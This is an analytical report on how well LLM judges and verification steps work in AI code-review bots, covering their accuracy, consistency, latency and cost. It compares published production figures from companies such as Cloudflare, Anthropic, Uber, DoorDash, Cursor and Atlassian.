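Judges repeated their verdicts less often on MT-Bench than in Smyth and colleagues' check of agents' reports, but consistency depends on the temperature setting as well as the question. Biskupski and Kleber ran 12 models five times each on 534 items, with questions such as whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. At a temperature of 0, each model's repeated verdicts agreed at least 95.5% of the time with every prompt. The researchers warn that repeating identical inputs at this setting may not reflect the variation in real use.

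Peng and colleagues tested six newer judges at a temperature of 1. Their overall scores on coding sessions had standard deviations between 0.25 and 1.08 points across runs. But an overall score can stay stable while the verdicts on individual items change, because a new error on one item can cancel a correction on another.

Majority voting over repeated judgments showed how much of the error came from verdicts that changed between runs. On coding sessions, three votes raised the scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points, and most of the gain came within five votes. On research reports, no model gained more than 1.2 points with up to nine votes.

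When GPT-OSS-120B judged coding sessions, using nine votes lowered the score by 3.6 points. The judge was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the requirements. A single call got 10.5% of these right, and a majority of three calls got only 6.5% right. Judging these requirements correctly would take a better judge or better evidence rather than more calls.

### What predicts agreement

The table shows several results on the same scale. For the research proposals, which the judge compared in pairs, the table gives the share of pairs on which the judge agreed with the experts.

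| Question | Judge | AUROC | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a research report meet a requirement? | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.95 | Peng and colleagues |
| Does a coding session meet a requirement? | GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | Peng and colleagues |
| Does a short function meet its description? (verdict only) | GPT-4o | 0.86 | Jin and Chen |
| The same question, with explanation and fix | GPT-4o | 0.63 | Jin and Chen |
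| Is a Java function correct? | GPT-4-turbo | 0.61 | Crupi and colleagues |
| Which research proposal do experts prefer? | Best model in the August test | 0.60 | Baig, Joren and Benton |
| Did developers like a review comment? | Gemini 3, plain prompt | 0.54 | Tantithamthavorn and colleagues |

The order of the rows depends on the models, which differ in age and ability, as well as on the questions. But Gemini 3 and the models in the TASTE rerun, though recent, did worse on questions of taste than GPT-4o did on short functions.

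The best single predictor of agreement is whether a reader can check the criterion from the text. Most of RuVerBench meets this condition. Code correctness is checkable too, but the judge has to work out what the code does when it runs, and GPT-4-turbo often failed at that. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed well with people on general preferences even though these had no right answer, probably because many of the responses differed so much in quality.

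A judge needs access to the evidence, as the signup and robot experiments showed for completion judges. The judges that Greptile and the code editor company Cursor use to decide whether developers fixed a reported problem have access to the later code. But complete evidence doesn't ensure a correct verdict. When Crupi and colleagues repeated their analysis using only functions that needed nothing beyond the language's standard library, the judges did no better. Length may also matter, since scores on RuVerBench were lower for the long coding sessions than for the shorter reports, though the two sets also had different kinds of requirements.

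The evidence that a written standard helps a judge is weaker than it seems. Crupi and colleagues also had nine people rate 1,163 short code summaries, with three ratings per summary. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but also works for rating scales. GPT-4-turbo rated the summaries first with brief definitions of the criteria, then with the full instructions the human raters had used.

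| Criterion | Agreement among people (Java, Python) | GPT-4-turbo, brief definitions | GPT-4-turbo, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the content | 0.81, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.63 | 0.52, 0.55 |
| Concise | 0.58, 0.57 | 0.40, 0.36 | 0.20, 0.03 |
| Easy to understand | 0.62, 0.56 | 0.29, 0.44 | 0.23, 0.38 |

The full instructions lowered agreement in all six comparisons. When the model reasoned step by step first, the full instructions raised agreement in three comparisons and lowered it in the other three. In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, added guidance mostly helped larger models, while many smaller models did better with simpler prompts. A team should therefore write a grading standard, then test whether the judge does better with the full text or a short version.

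A written standard may help more by making the human labels consistent. Crupi and colleagues first considered using an older set of ratings by 226 developers, but agreement on content was too low (alpha of about 0.2) for the ratings to serve as ground truth. The study's own raters, who had detailed guidelines, reached an alpha of 0.69 to 0.81. The two sets of ratings also came from different people and covered different summaries, so the guidelines may not account for the whole improvement.

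Agreement among raters only roughly predicted how well GPT-4-turbo agreed with them. The judge did best on content, where people also agreed most with one another. But it agreed with people more on Python than on Java, even though they agreed with one another more on Java. In Tiwari's study, a small judge agreed poorly with people who agreed closely with one another. Consistent raters make it possible for a judge to score high, but the judge must also be able to detect what the raters notice in the output.

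## What a judge call adds in time and money

Greptile's judge graded nearly at random and slowed the bot down. A better model or a clearer prompt might fix the grades, but the delay would remain. A judge can't start until there is output to grade, so it lengthens the critical path, the steps that determine when the developer gets the review.

The time for one call has four parts. The request waits in a queue at the model's provider. The model then reads the input, which is quick because it processes many tokens at once. It may reason before answering, and finally it writes the verdict. Reasoning and writing are slow because the model generates one token at a time. Roughly:

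time = queue + input tokens / reading speed + output tokens / writing speed

Reasoning counts as output even if nobody sees it, so a judge that returns a single digit can still take a minute.

### Ten comments judged in three ways

Suppose a bot has drafted ten comments on a pull request, and a model judges each one in a separate call. Each call's input is 10,000 tokens of instructions, diff and surrounding code, plus 100 tokens for the comment. The model generates 400 tokens, nearly all of them reasoning. Each call queues for one second, and the model then reads 10,000 tokens per second and writes 100 per second. Input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10 per million. These figures are invented, but they give about six seconds per call, which is not far from the roughly four seconds in Advani's experiment with agent transcripts.

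| Arrangement | Added time | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten calls, one after another | 60 s | 101,000 | 4,000 | $0.24 |
| Ten calls in parallel | 6 s | 101,000 | 4,000 | $0.24 |
| One call for all ten comments | 42 s | 11,000 | 4,000 | $0.06 |

If the bot takes a minute to write its comments, judging them one at a time adds another minute, while judging them in parallel adds six seconds. Choi doesn't say how Greptile arranged its calls, but sequential calls alone could make a bot feel very slow.

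A batch of parallel calls takes as long as its slowest call. If one call in 20 is slow, a batch of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one slow call. Sending many calls at once can also exceed the provider's rate limit, and the program then has to wait and retry.

The single batch costs a quarter as much as the parallel calls because the model reads the shared context only once. But it takes seven times as long, because one model writes all ten verdicts in sequence. Most of the time difference disappears if the judge returns only a score. With ten output tokens per comment and no reasoning, the batch takes about three seconds and the parallel calls about two.

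Batching may also reduce accuracy. In Peng and colleagues' tests, it did little harm on research reports but a lot on long coding sessions. Ten short comments on one small diff are probably more like the reports, but the tests didn't include review comments. But a judge that sees all ten comments together can detect that two of them report the same bug, which separate calls can't.

### Cloudflare's coordinator

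The most detailed production figures come from Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), in which the internet infrastructure company describes its internal review bot. When a developer opens a merge request (the name for a pull request on the code platform GitLab), a coordinator model starts up to seven specialist reviewers. They work in parallel on matters such as security, performance and documentation, and label each finding critical, warning or suggestion. The coordinator then makes what Cloudflare calls a judge pass:

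1. It merges findings that report the same issue.
2. It moves misplaced findings to the right category, such as a performance problem reported by the code quality reviewer.
3. It drops speculation, nits, false positives and findings that contradict the project's conventions. If it is unsure about a finding, it reads the source code to check.

It then follows a written rubric to approve or block the change. A single warning in an otherwise clean change still leads to approval, but any critical finding blocks the merge.

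Cloudflare's coordinator avoids two of the weaknesses described earlier because it judges findings from other model sessions and can look at the code. Cloudflare uses the system's most expensive models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, for this role and cheaper ones for the specialists, because it considers filtering and final judgment the hardest job.

The judge pass has to wait for the slowest specialist, so Cloudflare stops most specialists after five minutes, the code quality reviewer after ten and the whole group after 25. Developers still canceled jobs that looked stuck while a model was reasoning. Cloudflare almost eliminated these cancellations by logging a message every 30 seconds that the model was still thinking, although this didn't make the bot any faster.

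From March 10 to April 9, 2026, the system completed 131,246 review runs on 48,095 merge requests:

| Percentile of runs | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3 min 39 s | $0.98 |
| 90th | 6 min 27 s | $2.36 |
| 95th | 7 min 29 s | $2.93 |
| 99th | 10 min 21 s | $4.45 |

The average run cost $1.19. The bot reviews a change again when the developer pushes fixes, so the average merge request took 2.7 runs and cost about $3.25. The month's bill was roughly $156,000.

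Cloudflare doesn't report the judge pass separately, but the coordinator's token counts give an upper limit. The coordinator wrote 1,057 million output tokens, or about 8,000 per run. That is about half of the system's output, which totals 2,120 million tokens in the breakdown by model and 2,170 million in the breakdown by agent. At the 100 tokens per second assumed above, 8,000 tokens take 80 seconds to write, more than a third of the median review time.

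The coordinator's share of the cost is similar. The top-tier models accounted for about 52% of the cost, which suggests that the coordinator cost around $0.60 in an average run. This estimate is rough because the coordinator runs on a cheaper model for small changes, and the token counts suggest that the top-tier models also did some other work.

Both figures are upper bounds on what judging adds, because the coordinator also starts the specialists, reads developers' replies, keeps track of earlier findings and writes the review comment. Most of this work would remain if Cloudflare removed the judge pass.

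Cloudflare doesn't say how many findings the coordinator drops, so it is also unclear what the company gets for the money. The bot posts about 1.2 findings per run, and Cloudflare attributes this low number largely to lists in the specialists' prompts of what not to report. Such a list adds some input tokens but no extra call. The rate at which developers overrode the bot, 0.6% of merge requests, is weak evidence of how well it filters minor comments, because a developer doesn't need to override a comment that doesn't block the merge.

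An extra call also adds a step that can fail. If the coordinator's model is overloaded, the system switches to another, for example from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6. That keeps reviews running, but the replacement is a different judge by Biskupski and Kleber's definition, so the team needs to have measured its accuracy beforehand.

### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic sells a slower, more expensive code review with a separate verification step. According to the March 2026 launch post, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents search a pull request for bugs in parallel. Other agents then verify the candidates to remove false positives, and the system ranks the remaining bugs by severity. At launch, a review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 on average.

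Reviews have since become faster. Anthropic made the service generally available on October 15, 2026, and most reviews now take 6 to 10 minutes, according to the Chinese-language news report *Anthropic Claude Code 程式碼審查全面開放 效率提升三倍* (林, 2026). The service still verifies its findings, which means that much of the original 20 minutes was not needed for checking.

It is less clear whether the price has also fallen. In late October, Anthropic's documentation still listed $15 to $25, but it also still listed the old average of 20 minutes, so the price may be out of date too. Since then, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) has described a choice of Quick, Standard and Deep reviews for each repository, so a single average may no longer be very useful.

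The documentation says that the cost of a review depends partly on "how many issues require verification". A search that raises many false alarms is therefore expensive even if the verifiers reject them all, because the customer still pays for the checks. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) says that several verifiers vote on each finding in Anthropic's own process. In the illustration above, three votes per comment would still take about six seconds if run in parallel, but would raise the cost from $0.24 to $0.73.

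Engineers at Anthropic marked less than 1% of the posted findings as incorrect. This suggests that few false alarms were posted, although engineers may ignore a wrong finding without marking it. Anthropic doesn't report what share of candidate findings were incorrect before verification, so it is unknown how much the verification step helped.

An Anthropic review, at $15 to $25, costs 13 to 21 times as much as Cloudflare's average run. Little of that gap can be attributed to verification, because Anthropic's figure is a price to customers, Cloudflare's is an internal cost, and the two systems differ in how deeply they search. The AI researcher Nir Zabari, quoted by the software news site InfoQ (2026), estimated from the price that an Anthropic review uses around 3 million tokens. Cloudflare's runs averaged about 0.9 million, most of them at the reduced price for cached input.

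No company appears to have published how long a review bot takes both with and without its judge. Cloudflare and Anthropic give times only for whole reviews. A team can use its own logs to measure the delay a judge adds, which is the time between the last drafted comment and the last verdict.

### Repeated reviews

Reviewing a change can cost more than the price of one review, because many bots run again after every push. Anthropic's service can review a pull request once, after each push or only on request. Reviewing after each push multiplies the cost by the number of pushes. At Cloudflare's rate of 2.7 runs per change, a price of $15 to $25 per review comes to about $40 to $68 per change.

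Coding agents can push code far more often than people. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty review rounds overnight. At the launch price, fifty rounds would cost a customer $750 to $1,250, though later rounds may be cheaper than the first.

Delay also matters more in a loop where the agent waits for each review before it continues. An extra 80 seconds per round would add more than an hour over fifty rounds. The same delay hardly matters to a developer who has moved on to other work, and before Cloudflare built its bot, the median wait for a first human review was often hours.

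### Caching the shared context

Ten judge calls on one pull request have nearly the same input. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less for it when a later call starts with exactly the same text. The program should therefore put the instructions and the code first and the comment being judged last. If the comment came first, the calls would differ from the start and the provider could reuse nothing.

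If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price and storing them costs nothing extra, the ten calls in the illustration would cost $0.08 instead of $0.24. The calls can't all start at once, because the first has to read the context before the others can reuse it. If the program sends one call, waits two seconds and then sends the other nine, all ten verdicts arrive after about seven seconds. That is nearly as cheap as the batch and nearly as fast as the parallel calls, and each comment still gets its own verdict. Caching therefore gives a team much less reason to accept a loss of accuracy from batching.

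Cloudflare reports a cache hit rate of 85.7% and an estimated saving of at least $10,000 over the month. It uses the same base prompts in every run. It also writes the merge request details to a shared file, because copying them into seven prompts would multiply their token cost by seven. Caching doesn't reduce output, so the coordinator still generates 8,000 tokens.

### Skipping low-risk changes and using smaller judges

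Cloudflare sorts merge requests into three tiers by size and gives the smaller ones fewer agents:

| Tier | Lines changed | Agents | Runs | Average cost | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 | 2 | 24,529 | $0.20 | $0.74 |
| Lite | Up to 100 | 4 | 27,558 | $0.67 | $1.95 |
| Full | More than 100 | 7 or more | 78,611 | $1.68 | $5.05 |

A change that touches many files gets a more thorough review than its line count alone would give it, and a change to any security-sensitive file gets a full review. The two lower tiers made up 40% of the runs but only 15% of the cost. If every run had cost as much as the average full review, the bill would have been about $220,000, so the tiers saved at most 29%. The real saving was smaller, because a full review by seven agents would also have used fewer tokens on a small change.

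Line count is an imperfect measure of risk. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a production service that looked routine but would have broken authentication. Cloudflare's rule catches such a change if the file's path suggests security. Otherwise, the rule treats the change as trivial, though a coordinator and a general reviewer still read it.

A smaller judge costs less per token and is usually faster. HalluJudge, the Atlassian judge that checked comments against the diff, cost only $0.009 for each comment it assessed. But a smaller model may be a much worse judge, as Llama 3.1 8B was on RuVerBench. Cloudflare uses a smaller coordinator only for trivial changes.

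Shortening the judge's output may be safer. A written explanation that nobody reads is easy to drop, and in Jin and Chen's experiment, asking for a verdict alone led to fewer wrong rejections than also asking for an explanation and a fix. Reasoning takes four of the six seconds in the illustration, but cutting it is riskier where the judge has to work out what code does.

Some products let customers adjust the effort for the whole review. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced that users can set an effort level for each request through its API, with "Balanced" as the new default. A setting like this controls the total bill, but a team still has to work out whether the money is better spent on finding problems or on checking them.

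### Judging outside the critical path

A judge call causes no delay if nobody is waiting for its verdict, though its tokens cost the same. On the Claude Code team, according to Wang, a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context before the pull request exists. The author's agent can then fix the problems the reviewer finds before anyone else has to look at the change.

A bot can also review a change while the automated tests run. If the tests take eight minutes and the review with its judge takes five, removing the judge won't let the developer merge any sooner. But the developer would see the comments earlier, which matters if a comment leads to a fix and another test run.

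The remaining option is to post the comments immediately and judge them afterwards. The bot can then hide the ones that the judge rejects, but developers may already have been interrupted by them, which the filter was meant to prevent. Late judging works better for monitoring. A team could grade a random tenth of its bot's comments overnight to see whether quality changes from week to week. This would cost a tenth as much as judging every comment and wouldn't slow reviews.

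Teams can choose whether a review blocks a merge. Anthropic's review always reports a neutral result to GitHub, so by default a slow or failed run doesn't stop a merge. Cloudflare's bot can block one, which makes its delays and mistakes more disruptive, so developers can comment "break glass" to force an approval for an urgent fix.

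## Review bots that kept a checking step, and filters that replaced one

Cloudflare and Anthropic use a checking step but haven't published how much it improves their reviews. Uber, DoorDash and Cursor have published more about their results. Each checks comments before posting them and reports that developers act on most of those that pass. This seems to contradict Greptile's experience, but none of the three describes its check as a model rating the severity of its own comments.

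### A second model and fitted cut-offs

Uber's bot, uReview, comes closest to Greptile's design because it also scores each comment and drops those below a cut-off. Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond (2025), in *uReview*, describe four steps:

1. Three assistants with separate prompts look for bugs, violations of Uber's coding conventions and security problems.
2. Another prompt grades each comment and gives it a confidence score. The bot drops comments that score too low.
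3. A similarity filter merges comments that overlap.
4. A classifier assigns each comment a category, such as naming or missing null checks, and suppresses categories that developers have rarely valued.

In the best configuration Uber tested, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the comments and OpenAI's o4-mini-high graded them. Uber sets a separate cut-off for each assistant, programming language and comment category, using developer feedback and its own evaluations.

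Fitting a separate cut-off for each type of comment can compensate for a vague scale. Suppose the grader gives 0.6 to a comment about a missing null check and to another about a variable name. If developers have acted on 70% of null-check comments with that score but only 20% of naming comments, the bot can post the first and drop the second. Greptile's judge applied a single cut-off of 7 to all comments.

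But this method also makes it hard to tell what the grader contributes. Suppose half of a bot's comments are about correctness and developers act on 60% of them, while the other half are about readability and developers act on 20%. Dropping every readability comment raises the address rate from 40% to 60%, even if the grader's scores are random. Uber's developers disliked comments about readability, style and minor logging changes, so filtering by category may account for much of the improvement.

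Engineers who rated uReview's comments marked 75% of them useful. Developers addressed 65% of all posted comments, and the median review took four minutes. A year later, *Building uReview, Uber's Multi-Agent Code Review Engine* (Bond and Ketkar, 2026) reported an address rate of about 67%, and almost three quarters for high-severity issues. It also reported that only about 10% of comments receive any feedback, so the 75% may describe a small and unrepresentative share of comments. The four minutes hardly matter at Uber, where developers' wait for a first review grew from three hours in 2024 to nine in 2026.

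Uber compared graders on commits with known issues, with Claude 4 Sonnet writing the comments each time. F1 was 4.5 points lower with GPT-4.1 as the grader than with o4-mini-high, so the choice of grader seems to matter. But Roy Choudhary and colleagues give no results for Claude grading its own comments or for a version without a grader.

An older bot, RevMate, used the same model to write review comments and to check them. Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024) tested it at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft in *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*. GPT-4o wrote comments on a patch, then received them in a second call with a fresh context. The second prompt asked for only those comments that fitted the code, reported a possible bug or similar problem, and suggested a change. It also included examples of unwanted comments.

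Human reviewers then decided which of the remaining comments to publish. They accepted 8.1% at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft, and found another 15% and 21% useful as tips. At Mozilla they dismissed 33% as incorrect and 35% as trivial, so the filter let through many comments that its prompt should have excluded. The bot might have done even worse without the filter, but Olewicki and colleagues didn't test that.

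### Trying to disprove a finding

DoorDash's AI code reviewer tries to disprove each of its findings before posting it, and drops any that don't hold up. It runs on a machine with a full copy of the repository, so it can look for evidence outside the diff (Yarger and Rogal, 2026, *How DoorDash built an AI code reviewer engineers actually listen to*). For example, if a finding is that deleting a configuration option will break another service, the reviewer can search for code that still reads the option and drop the finding if there is none, but it can't use a search to determine whether a team will care about a variable name.

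DoorDash engineers changed their code in response to 60.2% of 2,256 settled findings that the company's review bot rated high or critical. The vendor tool that the company used before had an acceptance rate of 46%. A review costs about $3 on average, and its findings appear about seven minutes after the pull request opens.

The 14-point gain comes from replacing one whole product with another, so it doesn't measure the effect of the disproving step. Yarger and Rogal give the most credit to a different component, the "lead scout", an agent that reads the diff first and lists suspicious places without verifying them. Two other agents then investigate only those places. In the previous version, similar agents had to examine the entire change and sometimes missed critical problems. DoorDash also derives review rules from past reviews, incidents and internal discussions, and loads the ones for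 the part of the business the change affects.

DoorDash found that a cheaper model can cost more on an individual step. When a step required output in a complex structured format, weaker models sometimes produced invalid output and had to retry several times, while a stronger one succeeded on the first attempt. The same can happen with a judge that has to return a score, a category and a reason in a fixed format.

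Thacker and JD (2026), in *we built a hackbot*, make a more specific claim about disproving agents, based on bug hunting rather than code review. Their system searches companies' websites for security holes, which they report for rewards. About 80% of its early findings were false. They added a second bot whose only job was to disprove the first one's findings, and the share of false findings fell to about 60%.

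The share of real findings therefore doubled, from 20% to 40%. The odds formula used for Greptile's target implies that the validator passed real findings about 2.7 times as often as false ones. That is useful, but well below the factor of 5.2 required for Greptile's rise to 55%. The number of real bugs the validator discarded is also unclear. If it kept them all, it removed 50 of every 80 false findings. If it discarded half of them, it removed 65.

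Thacker and JD also report that 112 of 126 findings (89%) were real, including 35 bugs that someone else had already reported. A validator that leaves 60% false positives can't produce that rate alone, so the difference must come from later improvements or from the pair's own selection of what to submit.

Some security findings allow an external check instead. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), an agent that claims it can run its own commands on a website's database must give the validator two web requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and another for five. An ordinary program sends both and measures the difference in response time. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) uses an agent that tries to disprove findings and also requires a working test. About 58% of its 20,799 candidate findings survived validation.

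In ordinary code review, a checker can at least compare a comment with the diff. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a tool whose separate module removes comments that the diff contradicts. With the same Claude model, the tool reached an F1 of 25.1% and Claude Code reached 11.6%. Depending on the model, the tool posted 465 to 1,096 comments on 200 pull requests, while one Claude Code configuration posted 4,580. The paper credits the module with keeping precision high, but the comparison is between whole reviewing systems, so it doesn't isolate the module's effect.

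### Agreement between separate passes

According to Kaplan's *Building a better Bugbot*, when Cursor launched Bugbot in July 2025, the bot made eight parallel passes over each change, with the diff in a different random order each time. It grouped similar findings and dropped those that only one pass had reported. It then removed unwanted categories, such as documentation errors, and sent the rest to a validator model to catch false positives.

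The vote filters findings without asking a model to judge them. Suppose each pass has a 40% chance of reporting a particular real bug and a 5% chance of raising a particular false alarm. If the passes are independent, at least two of the eight will report the real bug 89% of the time and the false alarm 6% of the time. But if most passes make the same mistake, the vote will keep the false alarm, just as averaging doesn't remove a judge's consistent errors. The method also requires searching every change eight times.

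Between July 2025 and January 2026, the share of Bugbot's findings that developers resolved rose from 52% to over 70%. Findings per run also rose, from 0.4 to 0.7, so stricter filtering can't explain the improvement. Kaplan attributes the largest gains to a redesign in late 2025, which replaced the fixed sequence of passes with an agent that uses tools and decides where to look more closely. This agent was too cautious at first, so Cursor told it to investigate every suspicious pattern and report problems even when in doubt.

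Cursor varied the validator in some of its experiments, but Kaplan gives no results for it and doesn't say whether the redesigned bot still has one. In a user's log from the forum thread *BugBot raising Invalid Bug Reports*, bug detection took 2 minutes 27 seconds and produced four possible bugs. The "validation and filtering" stage took 0 seconds, and the bot then reported three bugs. A separate model call is unlikely to finish that quickly, so in this run the stage probably applied simple rules, or the agent had already checked its findings during detection.

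Bugbot has since become much faster. *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper, and finds 10% more* (Smale, Volkov and Zhao, June 2026) reported that 90% of runs finish in under three minutes. The average fell from about five minutes to 90 seconds, according to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarized Cursor's announcement. Smale and colleagues credit Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, and improvements to the software around it, and don't mention removing a check.

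### What these checks change

The table compares the checks with Greptile's severity judge.

| Bot | Model that checks | What it has to decide | What determines the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile, 2024 | Apparently the author model | How severe is the comment, from 1 to 10? | A fixed score of 7 |
| RevMate | The author model in a fresh context | Does the comment fit the code and report a real problem? | No score, only keep or drop |
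| uReview | Another company's model | How good is the comment? | Developer feedback and evaluations |
| DoorDash | Not stated | Can evidence from the repository disprove the finding? | No score, only keep or drop |
| Bugbot at launch | An unnamed validator | Is the finding a false positive? | At least two of eight passes, then the validator |

The three successful bots each change several things at once. Uber uses a different model and fitted cut-offs. DoorDash asks a factual question and gives the checker access to the code. Bugbot also uses a factual question, but only for findings that have passed a vote.

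Uber, DoorDash and Cursor haven't published tests of their bots with only the checking step removed. Their results show that a bot with a checking step can work well in production, but not that the step is the reason. They also don't contradict Greptile's finding about severity grades.

### A filter trained on what developers changed

Atlassian has published such an ablation for RovoDev Code Reviewer, the bot that wrote the comments HalluJudge assessed. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes comments and an LLM judge, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, checks whether each one is true of the code change. A trained filter, which is a much smaller model, then estimates whether a comment is likely to lead to a fix.

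This small model is based on ModernBERT, an open model that reads text but doesn't generate any. A post by Atlassian calls it the comment ranker and explains the training:

1. For each posted comment, Atlassian recorded whether the developer later changed the line it referred to. The answer became the comment's label.
2. The team added a final layer to ModernBERT that turns the text of a comment into a score from 0 to 1.
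3. In training, the model predicted the label for each comment, compared its prediction with the real one and adjusted its internal weights to reduce the error. It went through the whole set several times.
4. The team tested the result on comments that it had kept out of the training data, then chose a cut-off through A/B tests.

Training the ranker takes a few hours on graphics processors. It scores each comment without writing out any reasoning, so it should be much faster and cheaper than an LLM judge. It also gives the same text the same score each time. One of Atlassian's goals was to reduce cost, delay and random variation, although the post doesn't give timings.

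The ranker takes only the comment as input, not the code, so it can't detect that a plausible warning is false. It must give identical comments the same score even if one is right and the other wrong. It can still learn which kinds of comment developers tend to act on. Greptile's embedding filter learns something similar, but separately for each team.

Atlassian trained the first version of the ranker on about 10,000 comments from a limited number of repositories. When it extended the bot to all its internal repositories, the address rate fell from about 40% to about 33%. Atlassian attributes this to the narrow training data. It retrained the ranker on more than 53,000 comments from the wider set of repositories, and the rate returned to about 40%.

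Developers in the new repositories may also have been less inclined to act on any comment, which would lower the rate even if the ranker still worked. The recovery suggests that the old training data caused at least part of the drop. A team that applies a learned filter to new projects should expect to measure its performance and retrain it.

Changing the model that wrote the comments caused no such drop. Atlassian had trained the ranker on comments by GPT-4o and worried that it would fail on those by Claude Sonnet 3.5, but the address rate stayed about the same, both overall and within categories such as bugs and readability. This may be because the ranker recognizes types of comment, but the ranker could also have gotten worse while better comments from the new model hid the decline.

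The main obstacle for smaller companies is collecting enough data. A bot that posts 50 comments per working day needs about ten months to collect 10,000 labels and more than four years to collect 53,000. Greptile's embedding filter, by contrast, can start from a handful of downvotes.

### Removing the judge and the filter in turn

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues ran RovoDev with both checks, then without the LLM judge, then without the ranker. They measured the share of the bot's comments that matched a human reviewer's comment on the same change. To match, a bot comment had to be within ten lines of the human comment and make a similar point, as judged by gpt-4o-mini.

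Removing the LLM judge made little difference, but the paper credits the ranker with raising the share of comments in the right place by 20 percentage points, and the share that also made a similar point by 15. It recommends prioritizing a trained filter because LLM judges tend to be expensive.

The size of the ranker's effect is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. Before the two checks, 13% of the comments matched a human comment and 86% didn't. Afterwards the figures were 4% and 40%, which are probably shares of the original comments, since they don't add up to 100%. If so, the checks kept 31% of the matching comments and 47% of the others, and the matching share fell from 13% to 9%. Removing the ranker couldn't then lower that share by 15 points.

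The ablation is therefore weak evidence, though it is the most direct test of a judge in these production systems. It also tests only one small, old judge, and it measures how similar comments are to human ones, not whether developers act on them. A small effect is still plausible, because the judge checked only whether comments were true and so had little to remove if false comments were as rare as at Greptile.

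### Different ways to count an addressed comment

From July 10 to 15, 2025, developers resolved 38.70% of RovoDev's comments and 44.45% of human comments. RovoDev's rate isn't directly comparable to Uber's 65% because the two companies count differently.

| Bot | When a comment counts as a success | Comments included | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| uReview | Five new runs on the final code produce no similar comment | All posted comments | 65% |
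| DoorDash | The engineer changes the code before merging | Settled high and critical findings | 60.2% |
| Bugbot, January 2026 | An LLM judge decides that the merged code resolves the bug | Reported bugs | Over 70% |
| RovoDev | The developer changes the commented lines and resolves the issue in the next commit | Comments from one week | 38.7% |
| RevMate | A human reviewer publishes the comment | Comments that reviewers evaluated | 7% to 8% |

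Suppose a bot warns that line 40 can crash on an empty list, and the developer fixes this by rejecting empty lists in another file. Line 40 hasn't changed, so a count based on changed lines misses the fix. Uber's new runs would probably find nothing wrong, so the comment would count as addressed. If the developer instead renames a variable on line 40 and leaves the bug, the count based on changed lines includes the comment as a fix, while Uber's new runs would probably find the bug again. Atlassian's labels for the ranker depend only on whether the line changed, so they would wrongly record this comment as a success.

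Uber's method has a different weakness. If the bot reports an ignored problem in only 20% of runs, there is a 33% chance that all five new runs will miss it and Uber will count it as addressed. Uber will also count a false alarm as addressed if the bot raises it once and never again. Roy Choudhary and colleagues say that five is the smallest number of runs that virtually eliminates missed problems, but they don't publish the error rate.

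RevMate's results depend on which code changes are counted. Olewicki and colleagues followed 69 generated comments that reviewers at Ubisoft had published. Developers later changed the exact line commented on in 62% of cases, or 74% when changes close to the line were included. The figures for human comments were almost the same, at 64% and 73%.

A company can use human comments as a baseline for its bot if it measures both the same way. Atlassian did so, and its bot came within six points of its human reviewers. Uber says its bot does better than people because developers address 65% of its comments and only 51% of human ones. But Uber measured the two differently. The bot's figure relies on five new runs of the bot, while the human figure comes from internal audits and counts comments that the author considered a bug and fixed.

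Researchers also have to choose which comments to include. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) compares bots with people on GitHub. For people, it counts only comments that start a discussion thread, which excluded nearly half of the candidates. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) notes that industry studies differ mainly in which outcome they treat as evidence of usefulness. It cites a resolution rate of about 40% for Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against written best practices, a narrower job than finding bugs.

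Reactions are a more direct sign of what developers think, but most comments don't get any. For HalluJudge, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues collected 2,000 RovoDev comments and ended up with 557 that had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. At Uber, the share of comments with feedback is even lower.

### Cursor's ranking of its rivals

Cursor tried to avoid these differences by applying one method to six products. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, used an LLM judge to decide whether developers had addressed each comment before merging. The analysis covered public repositories only:

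| Product | Address rate | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Bugbot | 78.13% | 50,310 |
| Greptile | 63.49% | 11,419 |
| CodeRabbit | 48.96% | 33,487 |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.69% | 24,336 |
| Codex | 45.07% | 19,384 |
| Gemini Code Assist | 30.93% | 21,031 |

Even with a shared method, each product reviewed different code for different developers, which can have a large effect on the results. Cursor published its 63% figure for Greptile in April 2026. In Greptile's own A/B tests, its current version scored 43% in March and 52% in August. These scores are 11 to 20 points below Cursor's figure, a gap about as large as Bugbot's 15-point lead over Greptile.

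The judge may also be less accurate for some products than for others. Kaplan writes that when Cursor developed the measure, it checked the judge's verdicts on Bugbot's reports about internal code with the developers who had written that code, and nearly all were correct. Zhao doesn't report a similar check for the other products' comments. A bug report makes a specific claim that can be checked against the later code, but it is harder to tell whether a developer has followed vague advice about structure.

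The products also differ in what they comment on. Suppose two bots find the same bugs, and developers fix 70% of them. One bot also posts an equal number of style suggestions, and developers accept 30% of those. Its address rate is 50%, compared with 70% for the other bot, although it is just as good at finding bugs and has prompted more changes. Zhao interprets Bugbot's unresolved findings at launch as false positives, but some may have been real problems that developers chose not to fix.

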